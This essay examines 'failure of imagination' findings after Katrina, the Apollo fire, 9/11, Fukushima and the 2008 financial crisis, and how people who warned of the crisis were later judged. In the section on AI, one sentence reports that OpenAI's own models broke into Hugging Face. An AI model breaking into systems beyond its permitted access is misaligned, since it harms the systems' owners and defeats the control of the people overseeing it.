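In an experiment reported in *Attributing Blame* (2008), the political scientists Neil Malhotra and Alexander Kuo asked people to rank seven public officials by how much blame each deserved for the deaths and damage from Katrina. Some people, chosen at random, saw only the officials' names, while others also saw each official's party, job or both. People who saw party labels tended to blame officials from the other party. People who saw job titles based their judgements more on who had been responsible for what.

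A well-known warning could work like a job title by telling people who had a duty to act, or it could equally give each party something to use against the other. Bush's critics could cite the White House briefings, and his supporters could cite the mayor's late evacuation order. Malhotra and Kuo did not vary what people knew about earlier warnings, so their results don't show which effect a warning has. They also asked everyone to rank officials, so nobody could blame the storm or the floodwalls. A direct test would tell half the participants about the Hurricane Pam exercise and let all of them blame nature, engineering or government.

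Without such a test, Katrina only partly supports the idea that a foretold disaster turns attention from the hazard to the officials who were told. In January 2006 the Senate committee held a hearing on the exercise, where an opening statement called the hurricane a "predicted, known, and trackable event" (U.S. Senate). The warnings had gone to emergency managers and the White House, who had to answer for them. The Corps, which had designed the walls, did not publicly accept responsibility for their failure until June 2006.

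But the public could have directed its anger at the government's response even without any warnings. Viewers could see people waiting outside the Superdome within days, whereas engineers needed months to find out what had happened in the clay under a canal bank. People will blame a government that fails to bring water to a stadium for several days, whether or not it has held an exercise. The earlier warnings probably prolonged the anger and took away the usual defence that nobody could have known.

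People also responded to the hazard. At least four teams investigated the levees, Congress held hearings on why they had failed, and the Army Corps of Engineers built a new system for about $14 billion. The new system is stronger than anything the city had before, but it is designed for a flood with a one percent chance of happening in any year, or about once in 100 years on average. The Corps had described the storm behind the old design as a once-in-200-years event.

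## When is "failure of imagination" a true finding, and when is it an excuse?

A "failure of imagination," unlike the "failure of initiative" that the House committee found after Hurricane Katrina, means that the people responsible never conceived of the danger. That finding can be true, but it is also convenient for an institution to reach about itself, because few people lose their jobs for not having thought of a danger.

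Asking who in the institution had thought of the danger, and who had heard about it, helps to tell the finding from the excuse. If nobody had thought of it, the institution did fail to imagine it. If a junior analyst had, but the idea never reached anyone able to act on it, the fault lies in how the institution passes on and examines ideas. If someone with a budget heard the warning and decided that acting would cost too much, "failure of imagination" is an excuse for a choice that person should have to defend.

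### What Frank Borman told Congress

People often trace the phrase "failure of imagination" to the astronaut Frank Borman. On 27 January 1967, a fire broke out in an Apollo capsule during a rehearsal on the launch pad and killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee. Borman served on the board that investigated the fire and testified to both houses of Congress that spring.

The famous line comes from the 1998 HBO drama *From the Earth to the Moon*. In dialogue quoted on IMDb, a senator asks Borman what caused the fire, and he replies, "A failure of imagination." He explains that everyone had worried about a fire in space, 180 miles from the nearest fire station, but nobody had imagined one on the ground.

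The real Borman mentioned the 180 miles too, but to a House subcommittee, and the exchange went less smoothly. According to the House Subcommittee on NASA Oversight's *Investigation into Apollo 204 Accident* (1967), he said that a fire matters more at that distance from solid ground than on a launch pad. Representative Joseph Karth answered, "Unless you are locked in, Colonel," and Borman agreed. The phrase "failure of imagination" doesn't appear there or in his explanation of why the test had seemed safe, so it was probably the scriptwriters' summary. Borman put it more bluntly, telling the subcommittee, "We did not think," and calling this a failing on his part and everyone else's. When Senator Stephen Young suggested that hindsight showed negligence, Borman replied, "I guess you could call it negligence" (U.S. Senate's *Apollo Accident*).

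The engineers knew that capsules could burn. Before Borman flew on Gemini 7, the first American flight on which astronauts took off their spacesuits, his team studied fires in flight at length. They also knew of earlier fires at two military bases. A congressman asked about a 1965 report for the School of Aerospace Medicine on the extreme risk of fire in such conditions. Borman replied that he had known a fire would be very dangerous, but had overlooked the chance that one would start.

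NASA's way of classifying tests helps explain this. A test counted as hazardous if it involved a known source of danger, such as rocket fuel or a vacuum chamber. The rehearsal on 27 January involved neither, although the crew sat in pure oxygen at more than atmospheric pressure, surrounded by nylon and electrical wiring. Nobody classified it as hazardous, so it needed no safety review and the rescue team was not on duty. The hatch took about 90 seconds to open. Borman believed the crew would have escaped through one that opened in two seconds. NASA was already designing a new hatch, but mainly to make spacewalks easier.

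Donald Rumsfeld, then a young congressman, told Borman that there had been a gap between the actual hazard and NASA's evaluation of it. That describes the case well, because the hazard was known but nobody connected it with this test. Borman's testimony gives no sign that anyone weighed the danger and decided that precautions would cost too much. J. Leland Atwood, the president of the company that built the capsule, said that danger in a test without fuel would have been "a little bit beyond my comprehension", according to Time's *Space Blind Spot*. Atwood had a motive to say so, since his company was responsible for identifying hazardous tests, but Borman gave much the same account while accepting blame.

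### The unfamiliar and the improbable

The economist Thomas Schelling had already explained how a well-informed organisation can fail in this way. In his 1962 foreword to *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*, Roberta Wohlstetter's study of the Japanese attack of 1941, he wrote that planners tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable" (reprinted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). A possibility that nobody has considered seriously looks strange and therefore improbable, so nobody bothers to consider it.

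Schelling did not regard the attack on Pearl Harbor as a freak event. It was a long shot for Japan, but so was war with the United States, and given that Japan's leaders had chosen war, the attack hardly looks reckless. American planners had also forgotten that a good deterrent can make an excellent target. Rumsfeld, who was defence secretary on 11 September 2001, later cited Schelling's foreword in the *Author's Note* to his memoirs.

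If Schelling is right, a novel might help by making a strange possibility familiar. Two years earlier, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling (1960) observed that novelists had been more explicit in public than analysts about how a nuclear war might start by accident. He wanted analysts to take over the subject rather than leave it to novelists.

Wohlstetter warned that the signals that mattered are much easier to pick out after an attack. Anyone judging a failure of imagination therefore has to ask how an idea looked at the time, among all the others competing for attention.

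### Were the attacks of 11 September unimagined?

The 9/11 Commission quoted this warning at the start of *Foresight-and Hindsight*, chapter 11 of its 2004 report. The chapter lists failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. The executive summary, excerpted in OnTheIssues' *The 9/11 Commission Report*, calls the failure of imagination the most important. The chairman, Thomas Kean, also put it "above all" the others, but the Los Angeles Times' *9/11 Report Assails Failures* pointed out that intelligence warnings had for years mentioned aircraft as weapons.

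Plenty of people had thought of crashing an airliner into a building before September 11th 2001. In Tom Clancy's bestselling thriller *Debt of Honor*, published in 1994, a Japanese pilot flies an empty Boeing 747 into the Capitol, killing the president and most of Congress. That December an Algerian group hijacked an airliner, probably to blow it up over Paris, though they may have meant to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. In early 1995 an accomplice of Ramzi Yousef, who had organised the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, told the Philippine authorities that the two men had discussed flying a plane into the headquarters of the CIA. In 1998 American intelligence received a report that a group of Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center, and another about a possible attack on an American city involving a plane full of explosives. Analysts could not confirm either. In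 1999 intelligence staff at the Federal Aviation Administration listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among their main scenarios, but thought it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to negotiate for the release of prisoners.

Officials had also rehearsed something similar, as the 9/11 Commission recounts. In 1998 Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, ran a paper exercise in which terrorists seized a small jet in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would need the president to decide when pilots could fire, and nobody had set up a way to ask him. The exercise ended without settling the problem. Planners at NORAD, the command that defends North American airspace, suggested another exercise, in which a hijacked airliner from overseas would crash into the Pentagon.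 They dropped the idea early on as too unrealistic and a distraction from their main subject, a war in Korea, which closely resembles the circle Schelling described.

In May 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said she did not think anybody could have predicted that hijackers would use planes as missiles. She later told the 9/11 Commission that she should have spoken only for herself, because colleagues soon came to her with reports from 1998 and 1999. Her correction is more useful than the original remark because it shifts the question from whether anyone had the idea to why it had not reached her.

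The best-known warning is weaker evidence than its title suggests. On 6 August 2001 President Bush received a CIA briefing titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It mentioned activity consistent with preparations for hijackings, but the only hijacking plan it described was one to free a prisoner, and it did not mention using planes as weapons. According to the briefing, the FBI was conducting 70 full investigations related to al-Qaeda, which Bush said he found heartening. The 9/11 Commission found that the CIA had repeated the FBI's figure and that nobody had checked what it was based on. The briefing disproves any claim that an attack inside the United States was unthinkable, but Bush could not have learned from it what kind of attack to expect.

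### An idea nobody worked on

The 9/11 Commission knew about nearly all of these precedents and listed many of them. It argued that thinking of a possible attack is only the start. Since Pearl Harbor, American intelligence agencies had developed a method for avoiding surprise attacks. Analysts think through how an enemy might strike, work out which signs would reveal the most dangerous plans, and collect intelligence on those signs. Then the government sets up defences, or at least a way to get earlier warning. The agencies applied this method to al-Qaeda's interest in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The commission found no evidence that they regularly applied it to anything else al-Qaeda might do.

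The commission believed that analysts who planned an aircraft attack from al-Qaeda's point of view would soon have found that the hardest part was recruiting someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die. Flight training would then have become a sign to watch for. In July 2001 an FBI report from Arizona described possible terrorists taking various kinds of flight training. In August the authorities arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had aroused suspicion at a flight school in Minnesota, and the director of the CIA received a briefing entitled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". Nobody was looking for this sign, so the news changed nothing. The commission concluded that the old methods "were not really tried".

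Clarke's case shows how little a novel can do without such work. He told the commission that he owed his awareness of the danger from aircraft more to Clancy's novels than to warnings from the intelligence agencies. This is rare testimony that fiction alerted a senior official to a real threat. But Clarke did not, or could not, get the government to strengthen its defences against hijackers. He said a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more theory among tens of thousands of warnings, perhaps hundreds of thousands. *Debt of Honor* also left out the detail analysts most needed. Its attacker is already an airline pilot, so the plot gives no reason to watch flight schools.

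The finding is most convincing on the scale of the attacks. Before 2001, al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans, and some in Washington regarded the group as a nuisance. Even Clarke, in an angry note to Rice a week before the attacks, asked her to imagine the day after a strike that had killed hundreds, far fewer than the nearly 3,000 who died. Senior officials in two administrations told the commission they had understood the danger, but the commission doubted they knew how many people al-Qaeda might kill, or how soon.

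A failure of imagination explains less about the aircraft. The commission listed measures that might have helped, including stronger cockpit doors, more names on no-fly lists and air marshals on domestic flights. None of these required anyone to foresee suicide pilots, because they also work against hijackers who want hostages. The commission noted that agencies often accept that fixing an obvious weakness would be "too costly, too controversial, or too disruptive". That is a judgement about whether a fix is worthwhile, and ranking imagination first made it easier to overlook. The broadcaster RFE/RL (2004) gave a better balance on the day the report came out, when it reported the commission's conclusion that the attacks may have been a shock but should not have been a surprise.

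### A letter to the Queen

The phrase appeared in economics a few years later. In November 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, Queen Elizabeth II visited the London School of Economics and asked why nobody had seen the financial crisis coming. The British Academy, the national body for the humanities and social sciences, held a meeting to discuss her question. In July 2009 the economist Tim Besley and the historian Peter Hennessy sent her the Academy's answer. They blamed "principally a failure of the collective imagination of many bright people" to understand the risks to the system as a whole.

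The same letter undercuts this conclusion. Besley and Hennessy wrote that many people had foreseen a crisis, though not its exact form, timing or ferocity. They said few people in power wanted to listen because borrowing was cheap, households and governments were enjoying the boom, and banks were making a lot of money. These reasons for not acting would apply however vividly someone had imagined a crash.

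The word "collective" is still partly justified. A bank's risk managers studied the dangers to their own bank, and might do that competently while every bank made similar bets. Besley and Hennessy pointed out that no single authority was responsible for the combined result. This is a fair account of how thousands of specialists missed a danger that lay outside each one's job, and it resembles NASA's rehearsal. It does not fit a regulator or chief executive who had received a specific warning. The letter's wording was remarkably gentle for those people, and some of the people who gave warnings were well known.

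### Fukushima as a decision

Japanese investigators were stricter. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake sent a tsunami 14 to 15 metres high into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The water knocked out the cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for waves of about six metres. Officials at first said the tsunami was beyond anything they could have assumed.

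In 2008, TEPCO's engineers used an assessment by government earthquake researchers to calculate that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could reach the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Managers asked a civil engineering society to study the method further and built no new defences in the meantime. The company reported the figure to the nuclear regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the earthquake.

In 2012 an independent commission set up by Japan's parliament called the accident "profoundly manmade" and wrote that people could and should have foreseen and prevented it. The danger had been written down for three years and had reached executives with the power to spend money, so preventing the accident didn't require more imagination. Even an uncomfortable estimate is far easier to act on than a scene in a thriller, because engineers can use it to decide how high the wall should be.

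But in the preface to the English version, the commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, blamed habits of Japanese culture such as reflexive obedience. Gerald Curtis, an American scholar of Japanese politics, objected that blaming culture lets the people who made the decisions escape responsibility. In 2019 a Tokyo court acquitted three TEPCO executives, partly because it did not consider the 2008 estimate reliable enough to have obliged them to shut the plant. Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittals in 2025. TEPCO's managers could reasonably argue that the estimate was uncertain, but they could have protected the backup generators from flooding while they waited for a better one.

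### Does the phrase let people off?

Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins, who both taught at Harvard Business School, made the general case against findings of "failure of imagination" in *Predictable Surprises* (2004). They define a predictable surprise as an event that catches people off guard even though they had all the information they needed to anticipate it. Their main examples were the collapse of the energy company Enron and the attacks of 11 September. American officials knew that airport security was poor, that militants were ready to die, and that some had already tried to use planes as weapons. Airlines resisted the cost of better security. Prevention is sure to cost money now, while its benefits are uncertain and come later, and nobody gets credit for a disaster that does not happen. Bazerman and Watkins therefore conclude that leaders failed to act on what they knew, whereas "failure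 of imagination" suggests only that they lacked an idea.

One reply is that blame can make the problem worse. The 9/11 Commission said in its preface that it had not set out to assign individual blame, and its account gives some reasons. If analysts expect punishment for each warning they fail to pass on, they will pass on every warning, and Clarke already had far too many. Sacking the officials of 2001 would still have left their successors without anyone whose job was to study how al-Qaeda might attack. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center created a branch for strategic assessments that July, but its chief did not start work until 10 September.

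This defence works well for the analysts, whom the commission described as drowning in information. It is less persuasive for their superiors. A finding about an institution's imagination should lead to the people who decide how many analysts to hire, which exercises to run and whether cockpit doors need stronger locks. The commission partly did this by describing particular decisions in detail, but the phrase "failure of imagination" reached far more people than those details did. The columnist Georgie Anne Geyer complained in *Intelligence* that the report offered no real recommendations on imagination, its central finding. Chapter 11 does set out the four-step method, which is good advice, but it doesn't specify who should have to carry it out.

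### Hiring novelists

Some governments have sought help from writers and filmmakers in imagining threats. In the weeks after the September 11 attacks, an institute at the University of Southern California that worked for the US Army brought Hollywood writers and directors together to think up possible terrorist plots. Sigma, a group of American science-fiction writers founded in the 1990s, has offered its services to several federal agencies.

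France's defence ministry made the most organised attempt. It recruited a "Red Team" of science-fiction writers and illustrators, who worked with scientists and military officers until 2023 to imagine threats that France might face between 2030 and 2060. In one published scenario, stateless people form a pirate nation. In another, people live in separate digital versions of reality, and a city is hard to evacuate after a biological attack because its residents cannot agree that the attack has happened. The ministry kept other scenarios secret, partly to avoid giving ideas to enemies.

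There is little evidence on whether any of this works. No published evaluation appears to show that the French scenarios changed a purchase, a plan or a training course, though secrecy would hide some successes if there were any. The scenarios are set too far in the future to check against events, and even a close match could be luck, as it can with novels and films.

The American experience suggests a more practical standard, which is whether a ministry that hires novelists can name an official who has to respond to each scenario and a date by which that official must act or explain in writing why not. By 1999 the United States already had the idea that writers could have supplied, from a bestselling novelist and from its own officials, but it lacked people to turn the idea into defences and a list of warning signs. Without a named official and a deadline, planners may put a good scenario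 aside, as NORAD's did with the crashed airliner.

### The phrase returns for AI

The phrase is now common in warnings about artificial intelligence. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026), which marked the approaching 25th anniversary of the attacks, quotes Benjamin Buchanan of Johns Hopkins University, who told the committee that AI presents a similar kind of challenge. He said that the technology is advancing faster than government institutions are adapting, and that private companies hold the most important information.

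Buchanan's second point is about whether knowledge reaches the people who can act, and more imagination would not fix that. A government could picture every danger correctly and still not know what a company found in its own tests last week. The review's recommendation on "black swan" risks, meaning rare and extreme events that take people by surprise, has the opposite weakness, because the danger is known but the proposed response is vague. The House Intelligence Committee warns there that terrorists could use advanced AI models to help build a biological weapon, and notes that AI companies already try to prevent this, so the danger does not really fit the term. Yet the recommendation asks only that intelligence agencies and policymakers "carefully consider" how to stop it, without naming an agency or a deadline.

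It also deals only with people who misuse AI. The committee had held a hearing for the review on 21 July, where Congressman Josh Gottheimer warned of AI-driven threats, according to his office's *At Intelligence Committee Hearing to Review 9/11 Commission Findings* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, with no terrorist involved.

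## What happened to the people who had warned of the 2008 financial crisis?

Many people had foreseen a financial crisis, as the British Academy admitted in its letter to the Queen. A few had voiced their worries in testimony, a speech or a published forecast, sometimes in front of officials who could have acted. After 2008 several of them became famous, and journalists and investors began asking them what would go wrong next.

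### Brooksley Born's questions

Born, a lawyer, ran the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) from 1996 to 1999. This small federal agency oversees derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of wheat. Some derivatives trade on exchanges, while banks and their clients negotiated the rest privately, or "over the counter". Born recalls in Stanford Magazine's *Prophet and Loss* that nobody had to report these private deals to anyone.

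In early 1998 Born was considering asking the public whether the rules for this private market still made sense. According to Public Citizen's *Unregulated Derivatives Trading*, the Treasury official Lawrence Summers reportedly phoned her to say that 13 bankers in his office expected the worst financial crisis since the Second World War if she went ahead. She published her questions on 7 May. Within hours Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin and Securities and Exchange Commission chairman Arthur Levitt condemned them in a joint statement. They said they would ask Congress to stop her.

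In July 1998, Born told a House committee that outstanding contracts were worth $28.7 trillion on paper, with a market value of perhaps $860 billion (*Testimony of Brooksley Born*, 1998). Losses could reach ordinary Americans through their pension funds and local governments, and Orange County in California had already gone bankrupt. But the testimony is milder than its reputation. Born insisted that her agency had not formed any views on new rules, "tentative or otherwise". The most ominous line is her quotation from Greenspan, who said on the day he condemned her questions that nobody would know how vulnerable the market was until something tested it, "And eventually that's going to happen."

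Born had noticed that regulators could not tell who owed what to whom. She did not predict a housing crash, and the market for credit default swaps, a kind of insurance against a borrower's failure to pay, was still tiny in 1998. But the regulators' lack of information mattered enormously in September 2008, when the insurer AIG could not meet its obligations on such swaps and the government had to rescue it.

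Within two months of her testimony, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund holding derivatives with a notional value of more than $1 trillion, nearly collapsed, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York persuaded a group of banks to rescue it. This smaller crisis was a potential focusing event in Birkland's terms, but it didn't help Born. The following month, Congress temporarily barred her agency from making new rules. In 2000, after she had left, Congress permanently exempted most of the market from the agency's rules.

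### Raghuram Rajan at Greenspan's farewell

Central bankers meet each August at Jackson Hole, in Wyoming. The 2005 meeting was Greenspan's last as chairman, and the organisers meant it to celebrate him. Rajan, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), had planned to describe the benefits of modern finance, but became more worried as he wrote.

Rajan (2005), *The Greenspan Era*, argued that fund managers' pay gave them reason to take risks that investors couldn't see, because they gained a lot from high returns and lost less from poor ones. For example, a manager could sell guarantees against a borrower's default and collect the premiums. The fund would seem to beat its rivals at no extra risk until the borrower defaulted. Managers also had reason to copy each other, since a manager who failed along with everyone else could blame the market. Banks had sold many of their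 loans but often kept the riskiest slices, and might be unable to lend in a panic. Rajan concluded that these changes may have created a greater, "albeit still small", probability of a "catastrophic meltdown".

Federal Reserve governor Donald Kohn replied formally in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005), writing approvingly of a "Greenspan doctrine" rooted in the chairman's belief in private interest and technological change. Summers, by then president of Harvard, attacked the "basic, slightly Luddite premise" of Rajan's paper. He compared finance to transport, where jet aircraft have made the worst accidents bigger but hardly anyone would want to go back. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but one plane crash does not usually bring down other planes, whereas Rajan worried that financial firms had all taken the same risks.

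Not everyone in the room was hostile. In Walker's *Raghuram Rajan*, a podcast interview, Rajan remembers two people from private firms telling an unhappy Greenspan, "you've got to stop us from taking these risks". The Australian central bank apparently liked the speech too. Rajan says he gave no date for a crisis and was describing the system as he saw it. He knew he would look stupid if nothing happened.

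### Roubini, Shiller and Godley

Other warnings were more specific. Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University, told an audience at the IMF in September 2006 that America faced a housing bust, mass defaults on mortgages and a deep recession. The moderator joked that people might need a stiff drink. Another economist objected that Roubini had not used a mathematical model. In 2005 Roubini had written that house prices, after inflation, would probably fall by at least 30 percent in three years. They rose for another year, then fell by about a third, reaching bottom in 2012.

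Robert Shiller of Yale, who had helped create the standard index of American house prices, warned in 2006 of a "significant risk of a very bad period" with defaults, trouble in the markets and possibly a recession. In 2008 he admitted in the *New York Times* that he had been more timid in private. While serving on an advisory panel at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, he had mentioned bubbles only "very gently" because he feared that the group might shut him out. Shiller was already one of the best-known economists in the world, and a junior official would probably have said even less.

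Wynne Godley, a British economist at the Levy Economics Institute in New York state, started from the accounting principle that one person's spending is another's income, so a deficit among households, firms or the government must match a surplus somewhere else. American growth depended on households borrowing ever more. In 2006 Godley calculated that even a small slowdown in the growth of their debt would bring a long period of weak growth before 2010. In April 2007 the institute forecast that output growth would slow "almost to zero" by 2008, according to its *Why some economists could see the crisis coming*. The American economy grew by about 0.1 percent in 2008.

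### A search for the real predictions

After the crash, many people claimed to have predicted it, while many officials claimed that nobody could have. In *No One Saw This Coming* (2009), Dirk Bezemer, an economist at the University of Groningen, checked these claims by searching for forecasts that met four conditions. Forecasters had to explain their reasoning. They had to predict a recession as well as a fall in property prices, and say how one would lead to the other. The forecast had to be their own and public at the time, and it had to give some indication of timing.

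Twelve people qualified. Besides Roubini, Shiller and Godley, they were the American economists Dean Baker and Michael Hudson, the investors Eric Janszen and Peter Schiff, the newsletter writer Kurt Richebächer, the British commentator Fred Harrison, Steve Keen in Australia, and the Danish professor Jakob Brøchner Madsen with his student Jens Kjaer Sørensen. Born and Rajan are not on the list. Born had not forecast a recession, and Rajan would not have met the last condition.

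Bezemer knew that some forecasts, like some disaster stories, match events by chance, so he looked at how the twelve had reasoned. Lucky guessers should have little theory in common, but all twelve tracked debt and credit, which the models used by most official forecasters left out.

This is a good idea, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The shared theory is loose, since Schiff and Richebächer belonged to the free-market Austrian school and Godley was a Keynesian. People who dislike debt tend to expect a crash in most years, and Bezemer did not count how often people who reasoned this way predicted crises that never came. Richebächer was already saying in 2001 that the housing bubble would burst "in the foreseeable future".

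One of the twelve forecasts did not come true. Keen wrote in 2006 that Australia's economy would be in recession long before debt stopped rising, and might already be in one, but Australia got through the crisis without a recession. Keen did warn about debt, and Fabius Maximus' *Looking back at claims to have predicted the Great Recession* (2014) notes that he has often presented himself as one of the few who raised the alarm.

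Still, several people on the list had described the crisis in print before it happened, with reasons, so it is false that nobody saw it coming. The list cannot show whether a sensible official in 2006 could have picked them out.

### Prizes, posts and laws

Most of the people who had warned of the crisis did well afterward. Born received the John F. Kennedy Library's Profile in Courage Award in 2009. Rajan ran India's central bank from 2013 to 2016, and The Week's *How an Indian predicted at Jackson Hole a future danger* (2026) recounted his speech 21 years after he gave it. Shiller shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics with, among others, Eugene Fama, who doubts that anyone can reliably spot a bubble in advance. Newspapers called Roubini "Dr Doom" and quoted him often. Godley, who died in 2010, never became as famous.

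The best-known heroes of the crisis were investors, who hadn't needed to convince any officials. Michael Lewis's book *The Big Short* (2010) and its 2015 film adaptation follow a handful of them who bet against American mortgages and made fortunes. One, the fund manager Michael Burry, had to stop his clients from withdrawing their money while he waited for his bets to pay off.

The people who had dismissed the warnings did well too. Summers became President Obama's chief economic adviser in 2009. Kohn joined the Bank of England committee that watches for threats to the financial system. Greenspan told Congress in October 2008 that he had found a "flaw" in his view of markets. Levitt told Stanford Magazine that regulators should have thought harder about derivatives.

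In January 2011 the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), which Congress had set up, concluded that the crisis was avoidable and that people had ignored warning signs. It wrote that the greatest tragedy would be to accept that "no one could have seen this coming". Born, who had been a leading warner, was one of the ten commissioners and helped to write the judgement that the warners had been right. The vote was six to four, along party lines. Three of the four dissenters pointed out that countries with quite different rules had housing bubbles at the same time, which makes it less likely that better American regulation would have prevented the crisis.

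Who was right depends partly on what caused the crash, and experts have disagreed about that. Lo reviewed 21 books on the crisis in *Reading About the Financial Crisis* and compared them to *Rashomon*, a film in which each witness tells a different story. Born's warning looks most accurate if the main problem was hidden derivatives, Rajan's if it was bankers' pay, and Godley's if it was household debt.

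Of the people who had warned of the crisis, Born has the strongest claim to have changed the law, though others became more famous. In May 2010, as the Senate negotiated new financial rules, The Fiscal Times' *Controversy Dogs Efforts to Regulate Derivatives* (2010) reported that policy experts were recalling her attempt to regulate derivatives. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Obama signed that July, made traders report their over-the-counter derivatives and put many of them through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and collect money in advance to cover a default. It also gave Born's old agency power over most of the market. It took the crisis to get such regulation passed, and by then some former opponents supported it. Gary Gensler, the chairman who wrote the new rules, had supported the exemption of 2000 as a Treasury official.

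Rajan had suggested that top investment managers keep about 10 percent of their pay in the funds they managed until a year after they left. The Dodd-Frank Act required American regulators to restrain pay that encourages reckless risks. They proposed rules in 2011, 2016 and 2024 but had not finished any by the end of 2024. From 2011, the European Union required banks to hold back at least 40 percent of senior bankers' bonuses for three years or more.

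The others had less effect on legislation. Roubini wanted the government to nationalise insolvent banks in 2009, but it mostly gave them capital instead. Shiller proposed mortgages whose payments would fall automatically in a slump, but they were not widely adopted. Researchers at the Bank of England later used Godley's approach to build a model of the British economy.

### Is one good call a sign of good judgement?

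Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue that listening to whoever predicted a crash can be a mistake. Their paper, *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), sets out a mathematical model and tests it with two laboratory experiments and a set of professional forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*. Extreme events are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the evidence will seldom predict one. Forecasters who overreact to every alarming sign will predict many, so they are over-represented among those who get one right, as NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains.

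An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are 100 forecasters, 80 careful and 20 excitable, and a crash happens in 5 years out of every 100.

| | Each careful forecaster | Each excitable forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Years with a crash forecast, out of 100 | 2 | 40 |
| Crashes correctly forecast, out of 5 | 1 | 4 |
| False alarms | 1 | 36 |
| Missed crashes | 4 | 1 |
| Total wrong years | 5 | 37 |

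When a crash comes, about 16 of the 80 careful forecasters and 16 of the 20 excitable ones will have predicted it. Half of those who predicted it are therefore excitable, although only a fifth of all forecasters are. On average, the forecasters who predicted the crash are wrong in 21 years out of 100, compared with about 7 for those who missed it.

Denrell and Fang found the same pattern in the *Wall Street Journal* surveys, where economists who were better at calling extreme outcomes had worse records overall. The analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts had by far the worst overall record. But the data cover a short period that contains no financial crisis. Daily Speculations, a website about markets, complains that they run only from mid-2002 to mid-2005 and asks why the researchers did not use more.

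Counting errors also ignores that some do more harm than others. In the example, suppose that missing a crash does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. Each careful forecaster then causes 81 units of harm in a century (one false alarm and four missed crashes), and each excitable one causes only 56. The excitable forecaster becomes the better guide once a missed crash does more than about 12 times as much harm as a false alarm. An excitable adviser may be fine for someone deciding whether to buy a fire extinguisher, but could ruin someone deciding whether to sell every share they own.

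In the autumn of 2007 Meredith Whitney, a bank analyst, correctly deduced from Citigroup's accounts that the bank would have to cut its dividend (*The Prophet of Dollars & Sense*, Brown Alumni Magazine, 2009). She became a celebrity. In December 2010 she told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that 50 to 100 sizeable American cities, counties or other local borrowers could default on hundreds of billions of dollars in total, and suggested that the defaults would start within a year. Her reputation brought this weak warning much more attention. Investors were already pulling money out of municipal bonds, and they withdrew billions more. In 2011 defaults came to a few billion dollars and the bonds returned more than 10 percent. Detroit and Puerto Rico did go bankrupt later, but investors who sold on her advice lost money. Penguin Random House, which published her 2013 book on state finances, still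 introduced her by citing her 2007 prediction.

Others also made wrong predictions. Keen lost a bet that Australian house prices would plunge, and in 2010 he walked more than 200 kilometres from Canberra to the country's highest mountain as a forfeit. In January 2023 Burry posted the single word "Sell" on Twitter, and two months later he wrote that he had been wrong. These are anecdotes, and famous people's mistakes get more attention than other people's. Shiller is a partial counterexample, since he published a book about overpriced shares in March 2000, the month the technology boom peaked. But he had first told the Federal Reserve in 1996 that shares were too expensive, and they roughly doubled before they fell.

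Born and Rajan are harder to judge this way because neither forecast regularly. They described a weakness in the financial system, which can be real even if the system holds up for another ten years. Rajan is modest about his own warning. He told Walker that regulators constantly hear that the sky is falling, and that out of 15 people saying so, one will nearly always turn out to be right.

### What an outcome does to memory

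Rajan also described how, after a bank fails, someone goes through the files and finds a letter about the bank that the regulator ignored. It was one of 150 such letters, but by then no one is interested in the other 149.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this kind of hindsight in 1975. He gave students a short account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible endings, and asked them to judge from the account how likely the endings had been. Students who were not told the ending gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 percent. Students told that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38 percent, compared with 21 percent among those told no ending. Learning an ending made it seem more probable. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students who had been told the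 outcome to answer as if they did not know it, and most of the effect remained.

Hindsight can also make an unlucky decision look negligent. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, some people had to decide whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and only 24 percent thought it should. Others were told that the city had declined to pay and that a flood had followed, and 57 percent of them found the city negligent. The commission's verdict that the financial crisis was avoidable may well be correct, but the commissioners reached it knowing that the crisis had happened.

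A written warning has some protection against distortion because people can go back and read it, but they often don't. The Week's retelling presents Rajan as proved right against the leading figures at Jackson Hole, but it omits the words "albeit still small", which he used to describe the probability of a crash. If he meant them literally, the crash alone would be only weak evidence that he was right. The better evidence is that the crash happened much as he had described, with hidden risks, managers copying one another and banks unable to find cash.

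### A test for Cassandras

In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy tried to work out how to tell beforehand whose warnings are sound. Both had worked on the National Security Council, and Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, had himself given warnings before the attacks of 11 September. They call people whose accurate warnings go unheeded "Cassandras", after the princess in Greek myth whom nobody believed.

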